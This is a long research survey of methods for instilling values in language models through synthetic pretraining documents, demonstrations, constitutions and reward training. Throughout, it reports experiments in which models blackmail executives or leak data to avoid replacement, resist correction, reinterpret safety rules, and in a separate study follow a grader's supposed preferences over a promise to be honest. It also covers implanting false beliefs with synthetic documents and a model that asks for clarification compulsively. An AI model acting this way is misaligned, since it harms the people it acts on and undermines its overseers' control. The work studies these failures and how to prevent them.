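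A model that picked at random would choose the misaligned option half the time, so the baseline's 45 percent may reflect a small model's lack of any consistent tendency rather than misbehavior learned from science fiction. Two other models, which trained on the bad examples only near the end, give Turner's hypothesis clearer support. They chose the misaligned option 67 and 74 percent of the time, and 60 and 68 percent on questions without matching documents, all above the 50 percent expected from random choice.

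Filtering also lowered the rate, but it is hard to say why, because the researchers designed their list of terms to catch nearly all writing about misbehaving AI and it caught a lot of other text too, including a news report about a university discussion of military ethics. Adding good examples worked far better than removing bad ones, and doing both was only slightly better than adding good examples alone. This counts against Millidge's hope of raising models that never encounter bad values. Many of the successful documents describe an AI that considers the harmful option and explains why it will not take it, so a model that learns from them also learns what the harmful option is.

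Tice and colleagues also tried fiction, including public-domain novels such as *Huckleberry Finn* with a kind and steadfast AI companion written in, but it had much less effect than the documents about specific dilemmas. One reason may be that many of the words in fiction describe scenery and plot. The researchers acknowledge another possible reason, that the successful documents closely resembled the test. Those documents also had little effect on broader personality traits such as extraversion and agreeableness, so they may have taught the model how AIs behave in safety dilemmas without giving it a generally better character.

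### What remains after post-training

Nobody releases a base model as an assistant, so the effect matters mainly if it lasts. Tice and colleagues gave all their models the same supervised fine-tuning, on about two million conversations, and then trained them on pairs of better and worse answers. They also varied when the synthetic documents appeared. Some models trained on them throughout, some only during midtraining, and some only in an extra billion tokens at the very end, half of which were synthetic. These are the rates of misaligned choices on the questions with matching documents, before and after post-training:

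| When the model trained on the examples | Good examples | Bad examples |
|---|---|---|
| Never (baseline) | 45% → 35% | 45% → 35% |
| Throughout | 9% → 13% | 51% → 27% |
| Midtraining only | 6% → 24% | 67% → 45% |
| Extra billion tokens only | 1% → 15% | 74% → 46% |

The benefit of good examples was smaller after post-training but did not disappear. The model that had good examples throughout made misaligned choices slightly more often than before, perhaps because the safety conversations in post-training dealt with users' dangerous requests and not with AIs that seek power.

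Surprisingly, the model that trained on bad examples throughout ended up better than the baseline. Tice and colleagues suggest that a clear early picture of bad behavior gives post-training something definite to correct. They cannot fully explain this model's results, including why its rate of bad behavior dropped sharply at the start of midtraining, when the proportion of bad examples had not changed. Bad examples introduced late left models worse than the baseline, even after post-training. If larger models behave the same way, developers have less to fear from gloomy essays scattered across the web than from a concentration of them in the last stages before post-training.

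Ordinary post-training can achieve similar results. Tice and colleagues gave the same questions to Olmo 2 and Olmo 3, open models of about the same size that had never trained on these synthetic documents. The models chose the misaligned option 17 and 15 percent of the time, respectively. Both had trained on much more text, so the comparison is imperfect, but it weakens the case that only pretraining could produce the drop from 35 to 13 percent.

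A December 2025 summary of *Alignment Pretraining* reported that harmless further fine-tuning undid some of the post-training and pushed models back toward their midtraining rates. In the February 2026 version of the paper, however, the models stayed about where post-training had left them after fine-tuning on more than 700 million tokens of multiple-choice questions and Python exercises. When the researchers instead trained the models on bad medical, financial or sports advice, all four began giving misaligned answers on unrelated subjects, and the one with good examples was no better protected than the rest.

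All of this evidence comes from two-option questions, which measure what a model predicts an AI assistant would choose. As with Mythos 5, that may differ from what the model does in the middle of a long task. The models were too small for realistic agent work, and their post-training included no reinforcement learning on tasks that software can check. The researchers also had the resources for only one run for each mix of data. They did establish that pretraining text changes the pretraining prior, the behavior a model falls back on where later training gives no guidance.

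### Writing the assistant's character into pretraining

One explanation of these results is a theory called the persona selection model. Text is easier to predict for a model that can infer what kind of person wrote it, so pretraining should teach the model to simulate many personas, or characters with consistent traits and values. According to the theory, post-training selects and blends personas the model can already simulate, and the assistant inherits their values. If the theory is right, designers have reason to make sure that those personas include the character they want.

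Minder, Moskvoretskii and colleagues (2026), in *Synthetic Persona Pretraining*, tried to teach a model the assistant's character during pretraining. They wrote a constitution of 35 articles on subjects such as honesty, harm and power. They used a classifier to pick out the harmful documents in their pretraining text and added an equal amount of harmless text. Together these made up about 10 percent of all documents. For each of these documents, an AI model wrote a short first-person reflection, averaging 53 tokens, on what the document had said so far and which articles it touched on. The researchers inserted the reflection partway through the document, after a special marker that they would later use to introduce the assistant's replies. The model learned to predict both the document and the reflection, but could not use the reflection when predicting the rest of the document. It therefore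 still learned what people write about the world, while also learning how one character responds to it.

Post-training then had to connect this character to the assistant, a step that Minder and colleagues call persona binding. They fine-tuned every model on 300,000 conversations whose answers expressed the same values in the same voice. To see whether binding was necessary, they repeated the fine-tuning with the same user requests but ordinary answers, and most of the advantage on moral dilemmas disappeared. Using the matching marker made little difference by comparison.

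Another experiment shows more directly that the assistant kept something it learned in pretraining. The researchers removed every fine-tuning conversation that cited a particular article of the constitution, then gave the assistant requests that called for that article. A model that had trained on the reflections from the start still cited the missing article at 21 percent of its normal rate, averaged over five articles, while a model without the reflections never cited it. The assistant could have learned of these articles only in pretraining, though citing an article doesn't show that it would act on it.

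Writing the reflections in the first person seems to be important. In a trial with smaller models, third-person reflections lost most of the benefit on questions about the constitution. First-person reflections give the model practice at speaking as the character. Kutasov and colleagues' models may have lacked that practice when they distinguished between "you" and "Claude".

Minder and colleagues compared models trained on the reflections throughout pretraining with models trained on the same reflections only during midtraining. On questions about the constitution, the early models did best and the late ones hardly improved. The researchers also tested the models on dilemmas that the training had never targeted. In one, an AI discovers fabricated results in the trial of a life-saving drug, and can either report them or hide them so that patients keep getting the drug. The early models chose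 risky actions such as deception less often, but the late ones did not improve. The early models' choices ranked truthfulness and justice highest among 16 values. The other models favored learning and creativity, which the constitution does not mention.

These values were also harder to remove than refusals. The researchers altered the models' weights to disable the mechanism behind refusing harmful requests, and all of the models became easy to jailbreak, but the early models kept their lead on the constitution and the dilemmas. They also kept it after further training on chemistry lessons, although every model's scores fell. Mixing in a small amount of the earlier safety data brought the scores back.

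One worrying exception was the dilemmas where an AI can resist people's attempts to change its behavior or goals. The model with no reflections did best on these. A model can evidently absorb good values from its pretraining text without becoming more willing to accept correction. Designers will need that willingness most if they got some of the values wrong.

### Early or late

The two groups give developers different advice. Tice and colleagues recommend late insertion as efficient because developers can add documents to an existing base model and, if the result disappoints, try again without retraining from scratch. Minder and colleagues conclude that values should be present from the first token. On the risk dilemmas, their early models led the late ones by about 4 percentage points with 1.7 billion weights and 100 billion training tokens, and by 19 points with 3 billion weights and 500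 billion tokens. This growth is striking, but the comparison covers only two model sizes, and the researchers increased the weights and the training text together.

Model size alone cannot explain the disagreement. If late insertion stopped working as models grew, it should have done badly in Tice's models, which were more than twice as large as Minder's larger model and trained on about as much text.

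Tice's own figures resolve part of the conflict. Late examples look best before post-training, which then removes some of their effect. In the finished models, good examples in midtraining alone produced about half the improvement that good examples throughout did. On questions without matching documents, the midtraining-only models made misaligned choices 22 percent of the time, compared with 10 percent for models with examples throughout. A system prompt telling the model to be helpful, honest and harmless narrows the difference. The extra billion tokens at the end worked much better than midtraining, possibly because the good examples were so concentrated. The models with examples throughout also had about eleven times as much synthetic text as the others, so their advantage may come from quantity rather than timing. Minder and colleagues controlled for this by giving their early and late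 models the same reflections.

The tests also measured different things. Tice's questions and synthetic documents are both about AI safety dilemmas, even where no document matches a particular question. Minder's reflections are mostly comments on ordinary web pages, which have little in common with the risk dilemmas. Minder and colleagues found that late insertion worked at least as well as early insertion for resisting jailbreaks, which is closer to what their safety training covers. A plausible reading is that late text can teach a model how to behave in the kinds of situation the text describes, but values that must carry over to quite different situations need to be present while the model is still learning about everything else. Training models on each sort of document at each stage, and giving them both tests, would show whether this is right.

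Sam, Goyal and colleagues (2026), in *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?*, found a third pattern. With ordinary ways of generating text, their base models were safest when the interventions began after 20 or 60 percent of pretraining, once the model had already trained on much safe general text. But when they used tags on unsafe documents to steer the model's output, starting earliest worked best. The best time to start may depend on what developers want the pretraining text to do.

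A small amount of contrary training data can also undo late insertion. In *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining*, Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026) used midtraining to teach a model to assign trading ships according to a charter of fair rules. After fine-tuning on examples where the most profitable choice also followed the charter, the model followed the charter 90 percent of the time when the two conflicted. When 2 percent of the fine-tuning examples favored profit over the charter, the rate fell to 13 percent, although the model endorsed the charter in conversation about as readily as before. The experiment did not test teaching the charter earlier in training, so it cannot show whether that would have held up better.

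Noosphere89 hoped that early training would instill values before a model learned how to deceive. Minder's early models were trained on harmful documents and reflections on them together from the beginning, and still did better than the models they were compared with. This makes early insertion more practical, because developers would not have to keep harmful documents out of training while a model acquired its values.

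### Whether a model could see through invented documents

Tice and colleagues' method depends on a model learning from accounts of AIs that never existed. *Alignment pretraining could backfire*, an essay from June 2026, warns that a sufficiently capable model might notice that these accounts are invented. Language models are good at inferring where a text came from, and no other document in the training data mentions the invented events. Earlier research had suggested that models can also learn which kinds of document are reliable and use their information accordingly. A model that realized how much of its training text was fabricated might then see itself in another familiar story, about a child who rebels after discovering that its parents hid the truth about the world. Such a model would distrust its developers and might scheme against them. Later training might not remove this attitude,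 because it came from pretraining.

The essay calls this speculative and favors training data that does not mislead. Its example is Claude's constitution, which sets out principles but is not meant to change what Claude believes about the world.

One commenter replied that there was no evidence for any of this. A model that starts out with good values seemed to the commenter less likely to resent its training than a neutral model that has values imposed on it later. Developers also don't have to lie, because they can tell the model that the documents are synthetic and explain what they are for. The commenter doubted that this would make the documents less effective.

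The commenter also cited the best evidence available on whether models believe such documents. In *Believe It or Not* (2025), Slocum and colleagues fine-tuned models on synthetic documents that treated a false claim as true. To measure how deeply the models had absorbed the claim, they checked whether it affected answers to related questions, whether it survived a direct challenge, and whether the model represented it internally the way it represents things it knows. The implanted beliefs often passed these tests. The reliability of the documents' supposed source made little or no difference, which suggests that current models do not discount a text because of where it seems to come from.

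However, the essay pointed out that Slocum and colleagues had themselves found that beliefs contradicting basic knowledge of the world were brittle, and that the models represented them differently from real knowledge. The essay argued that documents about well-behaved AIs might begin to stand out in the same way as models come to understand the world better. Slocum and colleagues also used far less text, about 20 million tokens compared with the roughly 11 billion that Tice's group generated. The author knew of no good study of what synthetic text on the larger scale does to a model's beliefs.

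Another commenter doubted that a model would ever feel deceived. It would have to either understand its own situation during pretraining, which seemed unlikely, or remember the documents in detail much later. By then it would have trained on many other kinds of synthetic text, and would have no obvious reason to hold the documents against its developers or to expect its training data to be natural. The author accepted that a base model has no settled personality that could take offense, but suggested that a personality formed in post-training might draw on what the model had learned in pretraining about which documents were real. The author also distinguished stories about AIs, which make false claims about the world, from text that teaches mathematics, which doesn't.

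That distinction suggests a way to reduce the risk. Documents implying that AIs always behave well would contradict news reports about Mythos 5 and other models, and a capable model could notice this. Statements of how an assistant ought to behave would not contradict those reports. Minder's reflections carry even less of this risk because they comment on real documents and describe no invented events, although a model might still work out that no person wrote them. The second commenter raised the possibility of repeating real documents that might make a model more cooperative, which would avoid invention altogether, but suspected that there may not be enough of them.

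## Whether explaining values works better than demonstrating them

Examples of good behavior can fit several values, and an experiment in *Model Spec Midtraining* (2026) shows how designers can influence which one a model learns. Li, Wichers and colleagues trained two copies of a small base model, Llama 3.1-8B, on different sets of synthetic documents about why an AI called Llama prefers certain cheeses. In one set, Llama likes them because they are affordable and easy to find, and in the other because they are American. The documents imitate ordinary writing and include a survey of Llama's tastes in regional American food and a review, supposedly by Llama, of an organic Monterey Jack.

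The researchers then fine-tuned both copies on the same conversations, in which the assistant expressed preferences such as cream cheese over Brie. When asked about subjects those conversations hadn't covered, the copy trained on documents about affordability consistently favored cheaper items in areas such as art, transportation and fashion, while the copy trained on documents about America took more pro-American positions on economic and cultural questions.

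This supports the pessimists' point that behavior in training can fit more than one motive, since nothing in the cheese conversations favored one value over the other. But designers who notice the ambiguity can evidently resolve it with other data. The demonstrations mattered too, because models trained on the documents without the cheese conversations showed the intended values less strongly.

One can picture training, very roughly, as weighing the evidence for two values, a and b:

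P(a | demos) ÷ P(b | demos) = [P(demos | a) ÷ P(demos | b)] × [P(a) ÷ P(b)]

Here P(a) ÷ P(b) is how strongly the model favored a over b before the demonstrations, and P(demos | a) ÷ P(demos | b) compares how well the two values predict the demonstrations. Affordability and patriotism predict the same cheeses, so the second ratio is 1, and the preference that the documents produced determines the result. Gradient descent doesn't perform this calculation, but the calculation helps explain some later findings.

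Baines and colleagues found that documents could push a model with 110 billion weights toward either value in their trading-ship task. When the documents described dispatchers maximizing profit instead of following the charter, the model chose profit 92 percent of the time after the same neutral demonstrations. In the charter model, 164 contrary examples out of 8,192 reversed the behavior. If each of them raised the odds in favor of profit by only 10 percent, together they would multiply those odds by 1.1¹⁶⁴, or about 6 million. Documents can determine which value a model adopts when the demonstrations are neutral, but they may have little effect when the demonstrations favor one value.

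### Agents that learn of their own replacement

Li and colleagues also tested the method on a higher-stakes problem. A model handles a company's email and discovers that the company may replace it. It can try to prevent this by leaking confidential information or putting an employee in danger. To behave well, it must accept being replaced.

The researchers wrote a model spec about self-preservation. It explained how fear of being shut down can distort judgment, and why an AI with limited knowledge should distrust the idea that the end justifies the means. It also drew on Buddhist thought about impermanence to encourage calm about the model's own ending. They trained two open models from Alibaba on documents discussing this spec, and then on short conversations that followed it. None of the conversations involved handling email or using tools. For comparison, they trained other copies only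 on conversations in which the assistant also wrote out its reasoning, a method they based on OpenAI's "deliberative alignment". The models took harmful actions at these rates:

| Training | Qwen2.5-32B | Qwen3-32B |
|---|---|---|
| Before any of this training | 68% | 54% |
| Demonstrations with reasoning | 48% | 14% |
| Documents, then demonstrations | 5% | 7% |

Neither the documents nor the demonstrations alone came close to these results. The documents also reduced the number of demonstrations needed by a factor of about 40 for Qwen2.5 and between 10 and 60 for Qwen3, though these figures don't include the 41 million tokens of documents.

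The advantage shrank as the researchers added demonstrations. With up to 80,000 demonstrations that included reasoning, Qwen3's misalignment rate fell close to zero even without the documents. A harder test might still show a difference between the two methods, and this comparison rests on one training run for each amount of data. But it suggests that designers can also explain a value inside the demonstrations, if they have enough of them. Documents may keep one advantage, which is that they let designers teach reasons without directly training the model's private reasoning. Training that reasoning directly could make it a less reliable guide for people who monitor it.

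A reader commenting on the *Model Spec Midtraining* forum post worried that a model that already has an identity as an AI assistant might learn from the documents only that its developers want it to display certain traits and that it had better play along. The researchers replied that they normally use the documents on a base model, which has no such identity yet. For the replacement tests, they used models that were already assistants to see whether the method would help finished products. Nothing in the results suggests that these models were playing along, but a low misalignment rate can't rule it out.

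### Rules with and without reasons

Anthropic's constitution relies heavily on explaining values, while OpenAI's Model Spec puts more weight on explicit rules. A model that understands the purpose of a rule might work out what to do in a case the rule doesn't mention. But values can be vague, and a longer list of rules covers more cases.

Li and colleagues compared three specs with the same five core rules. The first contained only the rules, the second added the reasons for them, and the third added many detailed subrules and was as long as the second. They trained models on equal amounts of text about each spec. Adding either reasons or subrules made the models behave better than the rules alone did.

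The difference was clearest in how often models reinterpreted their own safety rules to justify a harmful action. With bare rules, Qwen2.5 did this 20 percent of the time and Qwen3 6 percent. Subrules cut the rates to 12 and 2 percent, and reasons cut them to 2 and 0 percent. A rule's wording leaves room for convenient interpretations, and a model that has learned the rule's purpose seems less likely to adopt one.

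In *It's Just a Small Weapon*, Khursheed, Morris and Roger (2026) found much less difference. They trained gpt-oss-20b, an open model from OpenAI, on three constitutions that also shared five rules. The first gave no reasons for the rules, and the second gave only the reason that the constitution assigned them. The third derived the other four rules from a rule to favor America. For example, it told the model to avoid harm because America's lead in AI depends on the world trusting American AI. The model trained on this constitution learned its reasoning, since it cited American interests when the researchers asked it to explain its choices. Yet the three models behaved much alike on tests of misalignment and honesty. After later training that rewarded them for breaking the rule against harm, they also argued their way around it about equally often.

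These findings may not conflict. Li's explanations gave the purpose of each rule, whereas loyalty to America is an odd reason for not hurting people and does little to help a model decide what counts as harm. Khursheed and colleagues also trained only one model on each constitution, and the models were all the same size, so they could easily have missed a modest difference. Still, their result counts against the idea that adding a reason to a rule makes a model follow it more faithfully no matter what the reason is. Researchers could learn more by giving copies of a model the same rules, with good reasons for some copies and bad reasons for others.

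### Explaining a refusal

Kutasov and colleagues studied the same question in Claude. They tested Claude Sonnet 4 in situations that tempted it to blackmail someone, sabotage research or frame a person for a crime, and it misbehaved 22 percent of the time on average. They first generated many similar situations, kept about 10,000 transcripts in which the assistant resisted the temptation, and trained the model on those. The misalignment rate fell only to 15 percent, even though every transcript showed the right behavior in a situation very much like the tests.

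The researchers then improved the answers without changing what the assistant decided. They added instructions to the system prompt while generating the transcripts, then removed them before training. The most effective instructions described an AI that opposes deception and argues openly against rules it finds unjust, but leaves the final decision to people. The resulting answers contained more ethical reasoning. In one, an AI considers falsifying its performance data because the company is judging it by an unfair measure, but decides to look for a proper way to raise its objection openly. Training on answers like this reduced the misalignment rate to about 3 percent.

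In terms of the earlier formula, an unexplained refusal is weak evidence because many motives predict it. The AI might refuse out of principle, out of fear of getting caught, or because it never considered the unethical option. A refusal that comes with ethical reasoning fits fewer motives, but a model that wanted its raters' approval could still learn to write the same explanation.

The best results came from training data that looked quite different from the tests. Here a user faces the dilemma and the assistant gives advice. The user could reach a reasonable goal by breaking a norm or avoiding oversight, and the assistant helps them think it through. The approaches compare as follows:

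| Training data | Tokens | Misalignment rate |
|---|---|---|
| None of the data below | – | 22% |
| Resisting temptation | 30 million | 15% |
| Resisting temptation, with ethical reasoning | about 30 million | 3% |
| The same, with more examples | about 85 million | 1% |
| Advice to users | 3 million | 1% |

The model trained on advice also did best overall on a separate automated audit for misaligned behavior, ahead of the models trained on test-like temptations. This result matters more than the savings in data, because training on test-like cases can improve a score without improving behavior elsewhere, as happened with Claude Sonnet 4.5.

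Claude Sonnet 4 wrote the advice conversations itself, because the more capable Claude Opus 4 was more prone to the misbehavior. The procedure had six steps:

1. Divide Claude's constitution into sections.
2. For each section, invent a user with a difficult and fairly important problem, such as settling a copyright dispute over AI-generated work.
3. Draft the user's message.
4. Review the message and improve it.
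5. Generate a reply, with temporary instructions to follow the constitution.
6. Reread the whole conversation alongside the relevant section, and rewrite the reply to fit that section as closely as possible.

The researchers left out some of these steps to see which ones mattered. Without the improvements to the user's message, the misalignment rate was 2 percent, too close to 1 percent to count as a real difference. Without the final rewrite, it was 19 percent, so the training had achieved almost nothing. The quality of the replies therefore makes most of the difference, and conversations about dilemmas are not enough by themselves. But the rewrite may have improved the advice as well as the reasons for it, so this experiment can't show how much the reasons contributed.

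The model's explanations also changed. In the blackmail test, a model has the goal of serving American interests and learns that an executive who is having an affair plans to shut it down. Models that chose blackmail often called it an "ethical gray area" but justified it by saying they could not pursue their goal once shut down. After training on advice, a model in the same position considered five options, including blackmail and spreading gossip about the affair. It concluded that the company's leaders had approved the shutdown through a legitimate process and complied.

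### Documents and stories about the assistant

Kutasov and colleagues think Claude 4 misbehaved mainly because of a gap in its safety training, which consisted mostly of ordinary chat. In their view, when the model worked as an agent, it fell back on its pretraining prior and continued the scenario as if it were the opening of a dramatic story about an AI. If that is right, developers can also reduce such misbehavior by changing what the model expects AIs to do.

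When the researchers used a large, carefully made set of their constitution documents and stories about well-behaved AIs for this purpose, the blackmail rate fell from 65 to 19 percent. The starting rate is higher than 22 percent because the models were different and the figure covers only blackmail. None of the stories was specifically about blackmail, and many described ordinary but difficult conversations with users.

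Stories can show both what a character does and how it reaches that decision. Many of the researchers' stories portrayed an AI with good "mental health", narrating how it set boundaries, handled self-criticism or stayed calm under pressure. Adding about 12,000 such stories to the other documents cut misbehavior by a further factor of 1.3 to 3. The researchers aren't sure that the psychological themes mattered, and think any stories about kind and ethical AIs might have worked as well.

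Kutasov and colleagues also tested whether format mattered by turning each document into a conversation in which a user asked about the assistant's values and the assistant gave the same information. Models learned the constitution better from the documents. The researchers suggest that models usually learn facts from this kind of text. If an assistant in a training conversation states facts that the model has never learned, training may teach the model that the assistant makes things up.

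Other companies have had mixed results. In OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?*, researchers trained a model similar to o4-mini on 340 million tokens of Tice's documents about well-behaved AIs. After further training in reasoning, it did no better overall on realistic chat and agent tests than a model trained on documents about badly behaved AIs. The researchers deliberately left out any safety training that might have connected the documents to the assistant's behavior. This omission may partly explain the result, since Li and colleagues got their large improvements only by combining documents with demonstrations.

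Google DeepMind's *Synthetic document finetuning for instilling positive traits* describes using both methods on Gemini 3 Flash. Example conversations improved the model's behavior on all four of the team's tests, one of which involved a client trying to get an AI therapist to endorse a delusion. Midtraining documents helped on most of the tests, often adding to the benefit of the conversations. But the team spent many weeks without getting good results from documents, and the documents often damaged the model's other abilities. This suggests that demonstrations can work well, at least when designers prepare them carefully. Google DeepMind's procedure was much like Anthropic's, and its team also considered critiquing and rewriting answers the most important stage.

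The same team found that demonstrations can teach unintended habits. To teach a commercial model when to act on its own initiative, they wrote conversations in which the assistant asked for clarification of an unclear request. Each conversation was sensible, but the model learned to ask for clarification all the time, even in response to "What is 1+1?" The examples showed only situations that called for a question, so, as in the cheese problem, they were consistent with both "always ask" and "ask when the request is unclear".

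### Concern for animals

Most of this research concerns honesty, self-preservation and obedience to rules. *Alignment midtraining for animals* (Brazilek and Tidmarsh, 2026) tests whether similar methods work for concern for animals, a value that developers have mostly neglected. Brazilek and Tidmarsh trained one copy of the 8-billion-weight Llama model on about 2,500 documents in the style of institutional reports, and another on about 2,500 questions with compassionate answers. On 26 new questions about subjects such as farming, wildlife and urban planning, the model trained on documents scored 77 percent and the other scored 40 percent.

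The comparison favors the documents because they were much longer. The model trained on them learned from 5.1 million relevant tokens, about 27 times as many as the other model's 0.19 million. An AI model did the grading, and nobody had yet checked its judgments against those of human experts.

The documents' effect also faded quickly. After fine-tuning on 2,500 unrelated examples, the scores were 48 and 42 percent, and after 5,000 both were about 52 percent. Brazilek and Tidmarsh suggest that the effect might have lasted longer if they had added the documents to a base model instead of one that was already an assistant. Minder and colleagues would presumably add them earlier still, since their own reflections did little to change a model's values when added late.

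More encouragingly, concern for animals carried over to people. The documents never mentioned humans, but the model trained on them showed more compassion toward humans than one trained on documents about urban density, and the difference persisted after further fine-tuning. This suggests that the model had learned something broader than a list of opinions about animals.

The study compares documents with conversations more than it compares reasons with examples, because its documents contain little moral argument. They describe animal welfare as something competent institutions attend to and get better results from, never as something the model ought to care about. A model could learn from this that kindness is useful, and might then be less kind when it isn't. To test this, researchers would need questions in which protecting animals clearly has serious drawbacks and no benefit except to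 the animals.

### Knowing a value without acting on it

A model may learn to describe a value before it learns to follow it. Google DeepMind's early midtrained models could name more of the traits the team wanted but did not reliably show them in conversation. In Kutasov's models, knowledge and behavior improved together, but what a model reported as its own beliefs still differed from what it reported as Claude's, even when the researchers added high-quality example conversations. They found the same difference in Claude Opus 4.5.

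The trading-ship experiments measured how well models follow rules that are described to them but never demonstrated. Baines and colleagues trained models on documents covering all seven clauses of the charter, then demonstrated only five. The models learned those five perfectly. On the other two, the documents raised the largest model's compliance from 19 to 53 percent, and a smaller model's from 26 to 37 percent. This gain shrank when the researchers replaced worked examples in the documents with general descriptions, so some of it came from the examples. That is a problem for designers who hope that explanations will cover situations they can't demonstrate. However, the charter's clauses were fairly arbitrary. One, for instance, gave priority to crews with fewer runs that year. A model might more easily extend a principle such as honesty, which it has already encountered in many forms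 during pretraining.

The tests are also rather artificial. Most present a staged dilemma with one obviously wrong choice, and a model may do well partly because it recognizes this kind of test. Mythos 5 attacked real people when it faced no threat of replacement, and a low blackmail rate is only weak evidence about how a model will behave in a case like that.

In December 2026, seven months after *Teaching Claude Why* appeared, Lindsey (2026), a researcher at Anthropic, wrote in *Interpretability team priorities update* that alignment training "often generalizes poorly" and that efforts to shape Claude's character often change its behavior only in narrow contexts. This is compatible with Kutasov and colleagues' finding that training on transcripts of simple refusals generalized poorly. But Anthropic had been using its improved methods in Claude models since Opus 4.5, so Lindsey's statement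 is a reason not to treat the best experimental results as typical.

Lindsey also reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing down its reasoning. As models do more of their reasoning this way, the arguments they give for refusing, even good ones, become weaker evidence of why they refused. Kutasov and colleagues switched off the model's private reasoning and trained only on explanations addressed to the user, so their results can't show whether those explanations reflect the actual reasons for its choices.

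The researchers don't present their methods as a substitute for good reinforcement learning. They don't expect a model that has learned the reasons for honesty to resist learning to cheat if its training tasks reward cheating.

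## What reward adds to, or changes in, a model's values

Reinforcement learning usually comes last, so any values a model has already picked up must survive training that rewards results. That training may also give the model new values.

### Reinforcing behavior and wanting reward

Alex Turner argued in *Reward is not the optimization target* (2022) that reward should be understood as a signal the training algorithm uses to make high-scoring actions more likely in similar situations. He suggests calling it a "cognition-updater" because the word "reward" misleadingly implies something a model receives and enjoys.

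Suppose a trainer presses a button whenever a robot puts trash in a can. The robot is processing information about trash at that moment, so training strengthens its tendency to notice trash, pick it up and throw it away. The robot may later work out that the button changes its weights. Turner thinks it would still have little reason to seize the button, because doing so would train it to press buttons rather than clear up trash.

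Turner calls an agent a reward optimizer if it reliably prefers getting the reward without completing the task over completing the task without the reward. Many people expected reinforcement learning to produce such agents because it selects for high reward. But if the goal in every training level is the only red object, training selects equally for reaching the goal and for reaching red objects. Because of the same problem of competing motives, a model trained with reward does not necessarily want reward, but it may not want what its designers intended either.

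Turner's argument applies better to an agent that starts with no knowledge than to a language model, which has been trained on text about reward and graders before reinforcement learning begins. If a model's reasoning already includes thoughts like "the grader will probably check this" and the model then scores well, training can strengthen that habit of thought. Turner has since accepted this point and now considers reward optimizers more likely than in 2022, but still predicts that ordinary reinforcement learning alone won't produce one. Turner also distinguishes having reward as a goal from the cheating seen in current models, which mostly consists of finding unintended ways to pass a task's tests. A critic argues that even a simple training algorithm could produce a network that plans how to get reward.

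### Testing whether a model follows its grader

A model that wants its grader's approval behaves just like one that shares its developers' aims, as long as the grader rewards what the developers want. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, found a way to tell them apart by changing what a model believes about its grader:

1. Train one copy of the model on synthetic documents in which the grader prefers one thing and another party, such as OpenAI's leadership, prefers the opposite.
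2. Train a second copy on documents with the two preferences swapped.
3. Give both copies the same tasks and measure how far their behavior follows the grader's supposed preference.

The documents never describe how an AI responds to these preferences, so the copies have no example to imitate. The researchers also avoided stating the preferences in the prompt, because a model might recognize the test. In one such case, a model sided with users because it predicted that graders would reward this.

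The documents had to describe two parties with opposite preferences. In early trials with documents about only one party, models assumed that the others agreed with it. For example, a model trained to please OpenAI's leadership learned that European law favored a certain coding style and concluded that the leadership did too. The researchers tested the improved method on three models they had trained to please a known party, and it identified the right party each time.

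They then applied it to checkpoints, copies saved at different points, from a reinforcement learning run for OpenAI's o3. The run aimed at improving abilities and included no safety training. On 14 coding tests, later checkpoints tended to follow the grader's supposed preferences more closely on matters of style, such as which quotation marks to use. In a more serious test, the model had promised a supervisor to be honest but could complete its task only by breaking the promise. It broke the promise at these rates:

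| Checkpoint | Grader supposedly rewards completing the task | Grader supposedly rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% |
| Late | 87% | 9% |

This is strong evidence that the late checkpoint's honesty depended heavily on what it thought its grader wanted. It also fits Byrnes's prediction that training for success will gradually make a model less decent. But it comes from a single run, and the safety training that released models receive might have changed the result.

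It also doesn't show that o3 had become a reward optimizer in Turner's sense. Nobody offered the model a reward for leaving the task undone, and the method can't distinguish a model that values approval for its own sake from one that seeks approval to protect some other goal. Both are a problem for designers, because either model may do well on alignment tests to win the tester's approval.

### How much reward it takes to change behavior

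Developers often limit how far reinforcement learning can move a model from its starting point. According to *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026), most practical methods include a penalty for this, either to keep the model's behavior varied or to preserve desirable behavior it already has. For a given prompt, training looks for the answer probabilities π that maximize

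E[r(y)] − β × KL(π ‖ π₀)

Here r(y) is the reward for answer y, E[r(y)] is the average reward under π, and π₀ is the starting model. The divergence, KL(π ‖ π₀), measures how far the new probabilities have moved from the old ones:

KL(π ‖ π₀) = Σ π(y) log(π(y) ÷ π₀(y))

The penalty is zero if the model hasn't changed from its starting point. The number β sets how strongly change is penalized, so a small β lets reward override the starting model more easily.

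The best solution has a simple form, for which *On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (2026) gives a short proof. Probabilities must add up to 1. Subject to that condition, setting the derivative with respect to each answer's probability to zero gives

log π(y) = log π₀(y) + r(y) ÷ β + constant

The constant is the same for every answer to the prompt, so it cancels out when we compare two answers:

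new odds = old odds × exp(reward difference ÷ β)

*Exponential families from a single KL identity* (2026) points out that physicists call this form the Boltzmann distribution. *Unifying ICL, SFT, KL-Regularized RL Through a Bayesian Lens* (2026) interprets it as a kind of Bayesian updating, with the starting model as the prior and the reward as evidence. At least in this idealized form, reinforcement learning therefore multiplies the odds the model already had rather than replacing what it learned earlier, so an answer that starts with zero probability still has zero probability after training.

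As an illustration, suppose designers want a model to make misaligned choices only 1 percent of the time. Tice and colleagues' base models made such choices 45 percent of the time after ordinary pretraining and 9 percent after pretraining with good examples. If every aligned choice earns the same reward, and every misaligned choice earns the same lower one, the designers need these differences:

| Starting rate | Starting odds | Odds at 1% | Reward difference needed |
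|---|---|---|---|
| 45% | 0.82 | 0.010 | 4.4β |
| 9% | 0.099 | 0.010 | 2.3β |

A reward difference of 2.3β would leave the first model misbehaving about 8 percent of the time. Good pretraining reduces the reward difference designers need, but a larger difference can make up for bad pretraining, provided designers can recognize the misaligned choices. If they reward the wrong thing, the same arithmetic means that a mistaken reward worth 4.4β would raise a model's rate of misbehavior from 1 percent to 45 percent.

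When designers give no reward, or reward both choices equally, the exponent is zero and the odds stay the same, so the two models would still misbehave 45 and 9 percent of the time. If real training worked like this, the pretraining prior would determine behavior in every situation that reinforcement learning didn't cover.

This last result does not hold for real networks, because they use the same weights in every situation. Rewarding one kind of behavior can therefore change how a model acts in situations where it received no reward, for better or worse.

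### When rewarded behavior spreads

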